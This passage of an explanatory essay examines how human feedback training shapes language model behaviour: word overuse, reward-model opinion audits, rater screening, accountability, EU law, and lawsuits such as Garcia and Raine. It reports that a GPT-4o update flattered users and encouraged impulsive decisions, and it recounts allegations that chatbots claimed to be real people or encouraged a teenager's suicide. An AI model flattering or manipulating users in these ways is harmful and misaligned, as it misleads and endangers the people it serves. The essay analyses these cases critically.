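Other habits, such as overusing certain words, have no obvious connection to anyone's values. The best-known example is "delve". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of a small Llama model that Meta released, one from before feedback training and one from after. Each version continued the same 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020. The version with feedback training used the verb "underscore" about 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the other.

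To see whether raters might have caused this, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because companies often hire raters there. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The participants compared pairs of abstracts that were similar in length and content but contained different numbers of the overused words. The researchers asked only which abstract they preferred overall. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

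That preference is real but very slight, and optimization would have to magnify it enormously. A 52.4 percent preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. Even if a single "underscore" accounted for that whole gap, the formula above would need a β of about 35 to make the word 29 times as common. Meta's raters may have liked such words more than these participants did, or the reward may have built up over several rounds of training. The two Llama versions also differed in other ways, including training to follow instructions and avoid harm, but Juzek and Ward don't think these differences explain why the words became more common.

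"Nuanced" fits the explanation worst. Its use rose more than any other word's, from about one occurrence in all of the earlier version's text, but participants chose the abstract containing it only 46.6 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have recognized it as a sign of AI writing.

Even if raters caused the overuse, it is unclear whether they were expressing their own taste. Younger people, or speakers of particular kinds of English, may prefer these words. But a rater with five minutes for two technical texts may also treat an impressive word as a sign of quality, in which case the vocabulary reflects the time limit. Juzek and Ward's comparison of the two versions is inexpensive, and a developer could run it before every release.

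OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, usually in a metaphor. The habit was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had instructed to be playful. Answers with that personality made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the uses of the word, which works out to about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest.

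During training, OpenAI used a separate reward signal to encourage the model's Nerdy personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, this signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Goblin mentions then spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, where they grew at nearly the same rate. OpenAI thinks it reinforced the habit by reusing the model's own answers as examples for later training. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

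OpenAI's instructions asked for playfulness, and goblins are playful, so a guideline author might have approved any one of these answers. Nobody reading answers one at a time would have noticed the problem, which was how often goblins appeared. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its coding product. A comparison with a model trained without the signal would show how many goblins the signal caused, but OpenAI has not published one.

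### Comparing models with groups of people

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues audited the opinions of language models with polls from the Pew Research Center. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, extended their method to seven open reward models. Each reward model scored every possible answer to 493 poll questions. Elle converted the scores for each question into percentages that add up to 100, and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question whose N answers run in order, such as from "a lot" to "none," the match is:

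match = 1 − D / (N − 1)

D measures how far the model's percentages would have to move along the scale to equal the group's. A match of 1 means the two sets of percentages are identical.

The reward models' opinions were closest to those of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The match was also good for groups with incomes under $30,000, and worst for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The order of the groups was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The overall match varied much more between models. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group barely improved the match.

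A high match with low-income Southerners doesn't show that they labeled the data, because the measure can produce a high match even for a model that favors no answer. For example, if a question has three possible answers and a reward model scores them equally, each gets a third.

| Group | "A lot" | "Some" | "None" | Match with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.95 |
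| United group | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.63 |

The model seems closer to the divided group, although it favors no answer. People with extreme political views probably give more uniform answers than others, which may be part of why they rank low. The measure itself, or text that appeared in the training data of all the pretrained models, could also partly explain why the order is similar across seven models trained on different data.

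Even if a model closely matches a group on clear opinions, only retraining could show that the group's labels caused the match. An audit is still useful for finding the groups a model serves badly, whatever the cause. Elle's audit covers open reward models and data mostly from the third quarter of 2024, so its ranking may not hold for the models that companies use now.

### What only the developer decides

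On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how its decisions produced a model that went against OpenAI's Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

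OpenAI trains with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with newer data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had said a few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

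The weights given to the signals can matter more than the signals themselves. With a weight w on the thumbs signal, a combined score might look like this:

combined score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by 1 − 3w. It leads by 0.1 points when w is 0.3 and trails by 0.2 when w is 0.4. Suppose the model starts out giving each answer half the time, and β, which sets how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers, is 10. After training, it gives the honest answer 73 percent of the time when w is 0.3 and 12 percent when w is 0.4. The raters' labels and the users' clicks are the same at both weights.

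The users who clicked the buttons had no way of knowing this. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a kind reply after a bad day is judging only that reply, but OpenAI turned many such judgments into a general policy. The model reflected users' momentary reactions, but users didn't choose how much weight those reactions received, and most might have rejected it.

OpenAI also decided what to test before a release, and it had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That evidence included the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly measured the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to win. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although none named sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the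 testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update.

OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and the metrics look good. These changes would give testers' judgment more influence over the finished model, but someone at the company would still have to decide for each launch how many uneasy testers are enough to stop it.

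The developer also chooses the criteria it gives to AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with grading rules that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with versions trained to play those values down. The emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

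Additions a company makes around a released model had a larger effect in the same research. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, with no further training. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A product team may see such a profile as a convenience for users and never show the results to the people who wrote the criteria.

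## Who is accountable for the behavior

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that it is safe to stop taking his heart medication, and he ends up in the hospital. A rater may have preferred confident answers, and a vendor may have given that rater only five minutes per comparison. A guideline author may have ranked helpfulness above caution, and the training staff may have optimized for the ratings strongly enough to turn a mild preference into a habit. A product team may have added a profile that made the model more likely to agree with him. Each of them could truthfully say that other people also contributed to the answer.

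Someone accountable for a model's behavior owes the people affected an explanation and faces some consequence if the explanation is poor. Causing the behavior isn't enough to make someone accountable, because a rater can produce a label without any real choice about it. It isn't strictly necessary either, since a manager can be accountable for what subordinates did. Coyne thinks much depends on what job the company gave its raters.

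### Three jobs a rater can have

A rater who extends the designers' judgment should pick the direct answer about medication if the company wants direct answers, even if that rater would rather send everyone to a doctor. A rater who supplies evidence knows something the company doesn't, as a pharmacist knows which drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. A rater with authority can bind the company to a decision it would not have made, as a verdict can.

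Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts, which a pharmacist gives, from evidence about what a community thinks, which a rater may be giving by calling a joke offensive. To learn the community's view, the company needs either a representative sample or people who are good at judging what others will mind. The table lists what Coyne thinks each job requires.

| Rater's job | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
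|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels from the designers, or agreement among raters | One verdict is usually enough |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement among raters | One verdict is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the share who said yes |
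| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority vote is a starting point |

If 60 percent of a community finds a joke offensive, the other 40 percent are not making a mistake. A company that dismissed raters for disagreeing with the majority would keep only those who find the joke offensive, and would lose what it was paying to learn, which is how the community's opinion is divided.

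The developer's responsibility also depends on which job the raters do. When they extend the designers' judgment, the developer remains fully responsible, because it could have changed any label it disliked. When they provide evidence or exercise authority, the developer has some grounds for not interfering, so Coyne thinks responsibility is spread "to some degree," though he doesn't say how far.

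The medication example suggests that a company can't shift much of its accountability to the people it consults. If it hired qualified pharmacists, asked them a clear question and got a wrong answer, it can say that it had good reason to trust them. It still has to answer for how it chose them and whether the finished model learned what they said. If a representative panel voted to let the chatbot discuss stopping medication, the company has to answer for whether it drew the panel fairly, which questions it asked and whether it carried out the panel's decision.

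Coyne considers the related objection that raters can't have independent authority over a company that designs their task and can hold them to account. He replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone. The comparison works only if the company can't easily take the power back. A government usually needs to pass a law to abolish an agency, but a company can stop inviting the panel.

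Coyne recommends different roles for raters depending on the question. He would let the designers decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since nobody else has much standing and the company has its reputation to protect. He would have experts judge medication doses. Who won the 2020 US election is a factual question, but Coyne would let a representative panel decide whether a chatbot should answer it or refuse, because that choice affects the whole public.

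He sees a reason to keep responsibility with developers, since someone should clearly be answerable when a model does harm. The drawback is that a small, unelected group decides for everyone. His plan would give several groups a say, but it doesn't specify who decides how to balance their answers when they conflict. Currently the developer decides, as OpenAI did when it added users' thumbs-up ratings to the signals that trained GPT-4o.

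### Selecting for agreement and claiming independence

Coyne argues that raters can't both extend the designers' judgment and hold authority over it. Raters have authority only if they represent the public independently of what the designers want. They lose that independence when they are screened for agreement with the designers, corrected with worked examples or overruled.

An invented case shows how much screening alone could do. A developer thinks its chatbot should refuse questions about stopping medication, and half of the people who apply to be raters agree. The developer gives applicants 20 test comparisons on various subjects and hires those who match its own choice on at least 15, which is the 75 percent that OpenAI used as a soft cutoff. Applicants who share its view on medication match it 85 percent of the time on average, and the others 65 percent. If each comparison is independent,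 93 percent of the like-minded applicants pass and 25 percent of the others do. The share of like-minded people among those hired is then:

share after screening = (s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Suppose half the applicants favor refusing medication questions, and 93 percent of them pass the screening, compared with 25 percent of the other applicants. Then 79 percent of the raters who pass favor refusing. If three of them vote on each medication question, the majority favors refusing 89 percent of the time. The company could then truthfully report that its raters strongly favored refusing, although the applicants were evenly split. Real screening may have a smaller effect. In InstructGPT, unscreened raters preferred the model's answers about as often as screened raters did.

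Other combinations can work. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because they are chosen at random. If designers want their model to follow an outside standard, such as the facts about drug doses, they should choose raters who know those facts, even if the raters disagree with the designers.

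Coyne calls it misattribution when a company describes its raters one way and treats them another. The serious case is a company that presents its raters as independent but selects them for agreeing with it. The raters then seem partly responsible for harm, although most of the responsibility remains with the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters differently in the two best-known early projects. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters for agreement, but said openly that it was aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." Anthropic said its raters could use their own intuitions, and it seems to have meant it. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, didn't filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

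Coyne does find smaller inconsistencies. Anthropic ran a chat channel where raters could discuss hard cases, which mixed the researchers' judgment into the raters'. OpenAI asked prospective raters which groups they could recognize offensive speech about, which looks like a search for independent evidence. But Coyne's exception seems to cover that question if OpenAI wanted raters who could spot insults its researchers would miss.

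OpenAI instructed raters to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless." A rater reading this can't tell whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the public's or their own, and different raters will probably guess differently. It is unfair to hold raters accountable for applying the wrong idea of harm if the company never said which one to use.

So Coyne has described a real danger without showing that it is common. Finding it at a company today would require both the company's public statements and its screening records. A labeling vendor often holds those records, and the raters who know how screening works have usually signed nondisclosure agreements.

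### When nobody seems responsible

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. Thompson held officials responsible if what they did or failed to do contributed to the outcome and they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. He was unwilling to blame only the person at the top or to blame everyone equally.

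Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added other obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias worried that the makers of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, so they may lack the control that would make it fair to blame them. There may then be nobody to blame. Feedback training partly fits this description. For example, nobody at OpenAI asked for a model that kept mentioning goblins.

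But a developer that can't predict a particular answer can still measure how often a kind of answer occurs, and it can withdraw a model. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. People expect a drug company to run trials before selling a drug, even though it can't predict which patients will have a bad reaction. Matthias's gap therefore excuses a developer more for one strange reply than for a pattern that a test would have caught.

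In *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are four gaps and that closing one can leave others open. There may be nobody who deserves blame; the people involved may be unable to explain a decision to those it affected; officials may be unable to explain it to the public; and engineers may not see preventing harm as their job. OpenAI did a lot to explain the decision to the public in its published account of the GPT-4o update, but it didn't say who, if anyone, deserved blame.

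Gaps like these can arise by accident, but a company can also benefit from them. In *Agency laundering and information technologies* (2019), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe how someone launders their agency by having a technology or process take an action and then letting it shield them from demands for an explanation. Coyne suggests the term "responsibility laundering" for cases where raters serve as the shield. A company would be doing this if it told reviewers what to prefer and then answered the man with the heart condition by saying "human reviewers preferred this kind of answer."

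### Whether raters and vendors share the blame

The case for blaming raters is strongest when they know the subject and act freely. A psychiatrist earning $350 an hour who approves a dangerous answer about suicide knows the harm it could cause, and could turn the work down. Thompson's test doesn't require anyone to be the only cause, so the psychiatrist can be responsible even if thousands of other labels helped train the model. The contractor who admitted choosing the worst answer on purpose has even less excuse, however little that choice affected the model.

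A vendor that supplies raters contributes more to a model's behavior than any single rater. It may decide who does the work, how much time they get and which of them to dismiss. The developer pays it for quality that depends on those decisions, and it can decline a contract that would force raters to skim medical answers. If it misleads the developer about the raters' qualifications, it should bear a large share of the blame for bad labels.

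Thompson's conditions of ignorance and compulsion are a good defense for most raters. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87 percent of data workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Many don't know which company they work for, or what it will do with their ratings.

Money limits their choices too. At the survey's median wage and 29 paid hours a week, a worker earned about $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker in that position who refuses a rushed task about chemotherapy may lose income that week. Even if the survey overstates these problems, the defense only has to cover the raters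 in this position.

Secrecy agreements weaken the claim that raters should have spoken up, especially when it comes from the company that required the agreements. Many raters had thought about the harm their work might do, since 74 percent of those surveyed were concerned that AI contributes to the spread of disinformation and 54 percent were concerned about surveillance. The report recommends that AI companies and their contractors let workers organize without fear of breaking restrictive agreements.

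Vendors can't use most of this defense, because they negotiate their contracts and some of them impose the deadlines and the secrecy. But they can fairly say that they don't control the training and that the developer could have checked the labels before using them. It would be fair to hold vendors accountable for recruitment, working time and honest reporting, and the developer for everything it wrote, checked or could have checked. An ordinary rater who tried to follow the instructions would bear very little responsibility.

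### What European law asks of the provider

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts most duties on the "provider." This is the person or organization that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. Because the definition includes having a system or model developed, a company that outsources the work is still the provider. A labeling vendor doesn't become a provider merely by supplying labels.

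The Act's most explicit rules on labeling cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers will have to manage how they annotate and label data, and describe their labeling procedures in a technical file. A company that supplies services or processes for such a system, which could well include a labeling vendor, will also have to agree in writing with the provider on the information and help it will give. These duties do not apply yet.

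A general-purpose chatbot is usually not high-risk in itself. The provider of the underlying model has to document its training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is meant to optimize, and how the provider obtained and selected its data. The list doesn't include labeling procedures. A regulator could reasonably treat the written criteria as a key design choice, but a provider might try to disclose only that it used human feedback. The provider gives this file to regulators on request and doesn't have to publish it, so the man with the heart condition couldn't use it to find out why the chatbot answered as it did.

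### Lawsuits over chatbot design

US courts are working out who is accountable for chatbots' behavior in lawsuits brought by users and their families. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead.

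According to Garcia's complaint, the characters stuttered to show nervousness, displayed dots as if typing, and in many cases insisted that they were real people. The app was rated as suitable for children of 12 and over until August 2024. None of this is a finding, because the judge had to take the complaint as true at that stage. Most of the features in the complaint are matters of style, and Coyne thinks raters should extend the designers' judgment on such matters. If he is right, the company can't pass responsibility for these features to anyone who rated the characters' replies.

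Lawyers disagree about what the order decided. US product liability law covers products but generally not services. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, from the law firm Winston & Strawn, quotes the judge's reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning supports treating the chatbot as a product, but only for claims about its design and on the facts as Garcia alleged them.

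The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations behind this ruling, including that Google first built the underlying model and took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Google argued that the complaint did not allege that the app contained any Google component.

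This is the closest the case comes to a labeling vendor's position. A plaintiff could argue that labels are a component of a model, as an engine is of a car. The argument would be harder against a typical vendor than against Google, because a vendor usually has no part in the training. It would be easier if the vendor had written some of the criteria. The *Garcia* order doesn't settle either situation.

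*Garcia* will not reach a verdict because Character.AI, its founders and Google settled it in January 2026, along with four similar cases. The terms were not available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, CNN). By October, Character.AI was bankrupt, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A family that sued it now might recover little even if it won, so future plaintiffs have a practical reason to look for suppliers with more money to sue.

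*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns written rules more directly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped him, and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety. Part of their case is about a change in OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. According to Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a campaigning newsletter by a public defender, OpenAI updated the rules two months before Adam's death and removed self-harm from the list of content the chatbot couldn't engage with. After the update, his use reportedly rose from a few dozen chats a day to a few hundred, and the share about self-harm grew tenfold.

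If the parents can prove that the change caused ChatGPT's behavior, the people who approved the change would be responsible, and a rater who followed the new rule would bear little blame. The timing alone doesn't prove it, because Adam's state may have been getting worse for other reasons. Removing a topic from one list also doesn't show what the new rules said about it elsewhere, or when OpenAI trained a model on them. The most helpful evidence would be the old and new guidelines, their dates, and tests of the model before and after the change, which a court can demand but an outside researcher can't.

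OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports its argument that he broke terms of service that forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The company also cited a clause telling users not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of truth, a fairly clear example of what Nissenbaum meant by owning software without liability. According to Orlins, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." A court will have to decide how much protection such a clause gives OpenAI when the user was 16.

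*Raine* is now one of 12 cases that a San Francisco court is handling together. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original request are about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs complain of "sycophantic design," among other things. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service," which could defeat the product claims if the court agrees.

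On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed suits against OpenAI, following one that Florida filed in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as making unfounded safety claims. The states present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. That conflicts with OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o episode, in which several changes that each looked harmless combined badly. Training records could help a court choose between the two accounts, especially if they showed how much weight OpenAI gave to users' approval and what its staff expected to result.

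### Whether the answers are the company's speech

Companies also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech blocks these claims, which raises the question of whose words a chatbot's answers are. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson were inclined to think that the Constitution protects the answers, partly because the answers may count as expression by the company that created the model. They gave more weight to users' right to hear the answers and to use them in their own speech.

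Peter Salib, also a law professor, disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). A chatbot has no constitutional rights, and he argues that when it produces a sentence, no person with those rights is communicating it.

Feedback training supports each side in some cases. When guideline authors write that a good answer corrects a false premise, and the model learns to do this, the correction conveys a message that someone at the company chose. This argument is stronger the more closely raters apply the designers' judgment. It is much weaker for the goblins, or for a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" that came from the pretrained model, because nobody at the company meant to express either.

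A developer that claims a model's answers as its own expression to escape liability takes a risk, because it could then hardly blame the raters or the unpredictability of training for the content of those answers. Arguing from users' rights avoids this risk, because readers can have a right to receive words regardless of who wrote them.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' speech, as the Free Speech Center reported, but she wasn't prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." The company had compared its chatbots to other protected media, and she wanted to know how they were alike.

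The free-speech group FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the result unfortunate. But she left the question open, and according to MLex she expected the company to support its position with evidence. The company's written criteria, and records of how closely the model followed them, would have been obvious evidence to offer. The case settled before she could rule on any such evidence.

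## What "aligned with human preferences" can mean

When developers call a model "aligned with human preferences," each main word in the phrase can be read in more than one way. "Human" might mean forty contractors or everyone alive. "Preferences" might mean what those people like, or what they judged correct under someone else's instructions. "Aligned" might mean that the model's answers resemble what people wanted, or that people's choices caused the answers.

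If a model is aligned with people's preferences whenever its answers match them, a chatbot that recommends a 20 percent tip is aligned with the preferences of American salon customers, but not with those of its raters in Manila. Someone who reads "aligned with human preferences" on a company's website can't tell whose preferences the company means.

### What a label records

A judge at a dog show may give the prize to a poodle whose coat fits the breed standard, even though she much prefers her scruffy terrier at home. Her verdict is sincere, but it reflects a standard that other people wrote rather than her own preference.

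Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters usually make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A rater says which answer is more helpful or more truthful, but may not want either one. On this view, Ouyang and colleagues went too far even in their careful claim to have aligned GPT-3 to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people," because those people were mostly stating how well answers met OpenAI's criteria.

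In the earlier example, the company's written criteria settle 70 of 100 comparisons. If a rater's own taste agrees with the criteria in 50 of those and decides the 30 open comparisons, then 80 of the 100 labels match what the rater likes. But the rater would have given the same label in those 50 whatever their taste, so only 30 labels depend on the rater's preferences. The company would therefore report 80 percent if it counted the labels that match the rater's preferences, and 30 percent if it counted only the labels that depend on them.

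Raters without detailed criteria still give judgments when asked which answer is more helpful, but they apply their own idea of helpfulness. Whether a label is a judgment or a preference is therefore separate from whose standard it follows. InstructGPT's evaluators gave both judgments and preferences, since OpenAI told them to apply its criteria and, in borderline cases, to pick the answer they would rather receive. Their rankings don't show which rule they used. A developer could find out by asking raters which of the same answers better meets the criteria and which they would rather receive.

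### When there may be no preference to report

A rater who follows instructions has a reason for the choice, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters sometimes have no settled view and choose only because the task requires it. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave close to random answers.

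Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behavior in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes," meaning the rater had no preference to report. In 14 others, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral reply about Kanye West as a role model 87 points and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

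These shares describe only cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't measure how often raters lack a preference. The classification also depends on the researchers' assumption that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. A person whose taste in greetings changes from day to day would be classified as having no attitude.

The overall rate of inconsistency is uncertain too. The main analysis found inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs of very similar items from PRISM, or 20 percent. In about half of the 136, the two answers weren't identical, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix that uses the same similarity cutoff on a much larger pool of pairs gives a rate of 55 percent.

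The most striking result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random)

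A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their scores. Raters with ratios below the median, the more consistent half, scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than raters above it. The researchers then simulated a small labeling project in which five raters score each prompt, and a prompt counts as harmful if most of them score it above 50. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. The appendix on this simulation reports counts instead, with 17 prompts flipping when all five raters came from the consistent half and 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half.

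This shows that the choice of raters can change many verdicts, but the ratio may not separate real preferences from empty ones. Suppose two raters score five prompts about animal cruelty, from a question about how shelters spot abuse to a request for help torturing a cat. In both raters' scores, a random selection has a variance of 1,000.

| Rater | Scores for the five prompts | Variance | Ratio |
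|---|---|---|---|
| Rater D | 5, 10, 50, 90, 100 | 1,544 | 1.54 |
| Rater E | 70, 75, 80, 80, 85 | 26 | 0.03 |

By this measure, Rater D is highly inconsistent and Rater E has a stable preference, but Rater D may have noticed that some of the prompts are harmless. If the filter removes people like Rater D, the remaining raters will seem stricter, which is what the researchers found. Some of the removed raters were probably careless, but the ratio can't show how many.

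With only five raters, chance can also affect the result. Removing a random half of the raters and counting the flips would show how much of the 18.6 percent comes from inconsistency. The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

Their test of wording is more direct. Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts asked for the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases and were within 15 points in 71 percent. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. With only three pairs, which one researcher judged to be equivalent, it's hard to conclude more than that the problem exists. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.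 "Preferences" is therefore a safer word for those easy comparisons than for moral and political ones, where it is most doubtful.

### How choices came to count as preferences

Developers treat labels as preferences partly because of an idea from economics. Economists have long inferred what people prefer from what they choose. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences obey certain rules of consistency, a single number for each outcome, called its utility, can represent them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how machine learning researchers adopted this approach and allowed for mistakes by assuming that people choose the better option more often, but not always. For two answers with utilities u₁ and u₂, the usual formula is:

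probability of choosing answer 1 = e^(k × u₁) / (e^(k × u₁) + e^(k × u₂)) = σ(k × (u₁ − u₂))

The number k measures how reliably the person picks the better answer. When k is 0, the person chooses at random. When k is 1, the formula is the one reward models use, with scores in place of utilities. Training a reward model this way therefore treats each rater as having a number in mind for every answer.

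The formula yields scores even when that isn't true. If raters have no preference between two answers and choose by coin toss, each answer wins about half the time and the reward model scores them equally. It also scores them equally if half of the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

Choices don't even show that people are trying to pick what they like. Reversing the signs of k and of both utilities leaves the probabilities the same, so a person who reliably picks the answers they like makes the same choices as someone with the opposite tastes who reliably picks the answers they dislike. Researchers assume that raters pick what they think is better, which was false of the contractor who deliberately chose the worst answers.

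Combining many raters' choices raises another problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF on pooled labels is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an option's score depends on its place in every voter's ranking. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
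|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model will score B about 0.3 points above A, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. If the developer had not shown raters answer C, the model would have scored A about 0.4 points above B. So the "human preference" between A and B depends on which other answers the developer generated.

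### A word that someone has to fill in

"Aligned" may be the vaguest word in the phrase. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compare it to the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's "empty signifier", a term with no fixed meaning that different groups can all support. Almost everyone agrees that AI should be aligned with human values because the statement leaves open which values and whose. But to train a model, someone has to write guidelines and hire raters, and those decisions determine what "aligned" means for that model.

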